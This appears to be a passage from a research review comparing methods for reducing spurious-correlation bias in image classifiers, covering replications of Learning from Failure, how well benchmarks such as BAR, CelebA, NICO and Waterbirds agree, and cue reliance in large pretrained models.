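Nam and colleagues tested Learning from Failure on two sets of photographs. They built one, Biased Action Recognition (BAR), from six pairs of action and place: climbing on a rock wall, diving underwater, fishing on a water surface, racing on a paved track, throwing on a playing field and vaulting against the sky. The training set contains pictures that fit these pairs, and the test set contains pictures that don't, such as someone climbing elsewhere. The photographs are real, but the selection strengthens the bias, so BAR's bias falls between a planted one and a natural one.

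The next table sets their results beside those of the teams that reran the method. Accuracy is in percent.

| Dataset and measure | Tested by | Plain model | Learning from Failure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAR, conflicting pictures | Nam and colleagues | 51.85 | 62.98 | +11.1 |
| BAR, conflicting pictures | Kuang and colleagues | 35.32 | 37.73 | +2.4 |
| CelebA hair colour, unbiased | Nam and colleagues | 70.25 | 84.24 | +14.0 |
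| CelebA hair colour, unbiased | Shrestha and colleagues | 80.3 | 77.8 | −2.5 |
| CelebA heavy make-up, unbiased | Nam and colleagues | 62.00 | 66.20 | +4.2 |
| NICO (animals in varied settings), average | Kuang and colleagues | 42.61 | 51.69 | +9.1 |
| Waterbirds (birds on land or water), worst group | Kuang and colleagues | 56.53 | 50.02 | −6.5 |

The gain on BAR in Nam and colleagues' own test is fairly solid for three runs, although their plain model's scores varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. Kuang and colleagues started from random weights, which may explain why their plain model did so much worse. They also describe a BAR training set in which 5% of the pictures conflict with the bias, whereas Nam and colleagues describe one with only the typical pairs. If the two teams used different versions, their scores aren't comparable, a problem that also affects Corrupted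 CIFAR-10.

Nam and colleagues' hair-colour result looks stronger on close reading. Learning from Failure raised accuracy on conflicting pictures from 52.52% to 81.24%. Because there are two classes, half of the unbiased test is aligned, and the implied accuracy on that half fell only from 88.0% to 87.2%. Group DRO, which uses gender labels, reached 85.43% on the unbiased measure, only about a point more than Learning from Failure.

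Shrestha and colleagues could not reproduce this. With the published setting of $q=0.7$, the method got 86% on the rarest group, blond men, but did badly on the others. After a search they chose $q=0.1$, which weakens the preference for easy pictures. Their plain model, tuned the same way, was ten points better than Nam and colleagues', so the method had less room to improve on it. They ran each method on CelebA only once, so the difference of 2.5 points is uncertain, but that can't account for a gain of 14.

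In one set of experiments, the value of $q$ that worked on Corrupted CIFAR-10 failed on faces. Tuning looks easy with a corruption bias because researchers can generate balanced test images without extra labelling. On a natural dataset, someone has to label a tuning set first, and the best settings may be different.

### Whether datasets agree on the best method

Kuang and colleagues ran the same five methods on Corrupted CIFAR-10 and on three sets of photographs, so the methods' rankings can be compared. In the table, "filtered" means that the method removes pictures that probably conflict with the bias before it trains the biased network.

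| Method | Corrupted CIFAR-10, strong bias | BAR | NICO | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 35.4 | 35.3 | 42.6 | 56.5 |
| Learning from Failure | 39.0 | 37.7 | 51.7 | 50.0 |
| Learning from Failure, filtered | 36.6 | 38.4 | 44.1 | 53.0 |
| Feature swapping | 39.5 | 59.1 | 39.7 | 56.8 |
| Feature swapping, filtered | 38.6 | 62.7 | 39.6 | 53.9 |

The rank correlation with Corrupted CIFAR-10 is 0.5 for BAR, −0.1 for NICO and 0.1 for Waterbirds. Five methods are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but they provide no evidence that the corruption set can be used to choose the right method for photographs. Feature swapping is 24 points better than the plain model on BAR but three points worse on NICO.

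The photograph sets also rank methods differently. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared 22 methods and found that the best one on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, a relative of NICO. They propose three requirements for a benchmark. A plain model must do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods must get different scores, and the benchmark must rank methods as similar benchmarks do.

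For the last requirement they need a measure of similarity. They train one plain model and one that gives rare groups more weight, then compare how well each explains the worst group of test pictures:

$$K=\log\frac{P(Y\mid X,\ \text{reweighted model})}{P(Y\mid X,\ \text{plain model})}$$

Here $X$ stands for the pictures in that group and $Y$ for their labels. A high $K$ means the bias is the main difficulty. $K$ is 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds, 0.80 for Colored MNIST and −0.47 for NICO++. Unlike the conflict ratio, $K$ also depends on how easily the given network learns the cue and the object.

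An artificial origin does not disqualify a benchmark under these tests. Waterbirds, which has artificially added backgrounds, and a version of it with urban and rural scenes agreed best with similar benchmarks. MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, did not meet that requirement, and ImageNetBG, which tests reliance on backgrounds, met none of the three. The benchmarks did not include any corruption sets.

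Bell and colleagues advise choosing the method that does best on the valid benchmark with the closest $K$. Their test of this advice is less encouraging than their summary suggests. Over eight datasets, methods chosen this way beat Group DRO, the best method on average over all benchmarks, by only 0.35 points. They did 0.5 points worse than simple resampling, the best on average over the valid benchmarks. Most of that shortfall comes from a dataset of cats and dogs photographed indoors and outdoors, for which the nearest benchmark was Colored MNIST, a set of coloured digits. The method that did best on Colored MNIST scored 72.3% on these photographs, against 80.0% for resampling. This is a single case, but it is the only one in the test where a method for photographs was chosen using coloured digits.

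Resampling also did very well on Corrupted CIFAR-10 in the comparison by Asaad and colleagues. Balancing the groups works on both artificial and natural biases when there is a single bias that is known and labelled, but it fails when there are many. This is the only result in this literature that seems to carry over to natural biases.

Rankings of methods also depend on the training settings. *Different Horses for Different Courses* (2024) varied the batch size, learning rate and network design for seven bias-mitigation methods on seven tabular datasets, and found trends that don't show up under a single standard setting. For text, Qiu and colleagues point out that MultiNLI and a collection of online comments lack the clean separation between cue and target that planted biases have. The debiasing methods they tried did poorly on these real datasets.

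### Large pretrained models

Most of these experiments used small networks. Modest pretraining gives little protection against a corruption bias. De Moura Matos and colleagues started their plain model from ImageNet weights, and at a conflict ratio of 1% it scored only about a point higher than Lee and colleagues' plain model.

The closest evidence for models trained on far more pictures concerns natural cues. For each of 100 classes, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 photographs that show a cue without the object, such as a feeder without a hummingbird. They measured how often a model gives a real hummingbird a higher hummingbird score than one of these pictures, with 1 meaning always. A ConvNeXt-L trained on ImageNet alone scored 0.803, and one pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k scored 0.910. Two CLIP models pretrained on two billion captioned web pictures scored 0.879 and 0.912, so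 extra data reduced the reliance on cues but didn't remove it. The test is somewhat biased against the models, because the team kept only pictures that had fooled at least two of four classifiers.

*SpurLens* (2025) looks for the same weakness in models that answer questions about pictures. It compares a model's accuracy on pictures with and without a suspected cue. For the great white shark, the presence of other fish changed accuracy by 20.7 points for LLaVA 1.6 and 14.0 points for GPT-4o mini. These gaps are probably overestimates, because the method reports the largest gap among up to 32 candidate cues. Newer models may also do better.

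Neither result shows whether a large model would learn to predict "frog" from frost. A model that has seen millions of frosted, foggy and noisy pictures might keep the object and the corruption separate, or it might represent the corruption so clearly that a new final layer learns to use it first. Wang's finding that noise dominated DINO's features points to the second possibility. Testing this would take little compute, since it only requires freezing the model, training one final layer on the biased set and another on an unbiased version, and comparing the two.

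### When to use a corruption bias

A corruption bias can show whether a method that claims to find an unknown bias really finds it, at what conflict ratio the method stops working, and how much of the lost accuracy it recovers. Recovery can't be measured this way on natural datasets, because nobody can measure the accuracy a model would reach without the bias. Testing on a corruption bias is also a quick way to reject methods that fail even when the cue is obvious, but it can lead researchers to reject a method that works on a natural bias. Group DRO, for example, did much worse than a plain model on seven planted biases but much better on CelebA.

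To choose a method for a product, the tester needs photographs from the intended use rather than results on artificial biases. At least the test photographs need labels for the suspected cue. The comparison should include the plain model, tuned as much as the other methods, and also resampling if the training photographs have these labels.

A paper that reports Corrupted CIFAR-10 can use the same code to add three checks: a version without bias, a version in which only one corruption is tied to a class, and a version with a second planted cue. If a method loses ten points on the unbiased version, its users need to know that before they apply it to data they have not examined. The paper also needs at least two dissimilar natural datasets, such as CelebA hair colour, where the bias is strong and labelled, and NICO, where the contexts vary more. The hyperparameters should stay fixed across all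 the datasets or follow one stated rule, because a value of $q$ chosen on corruptions may be wrong for faces.
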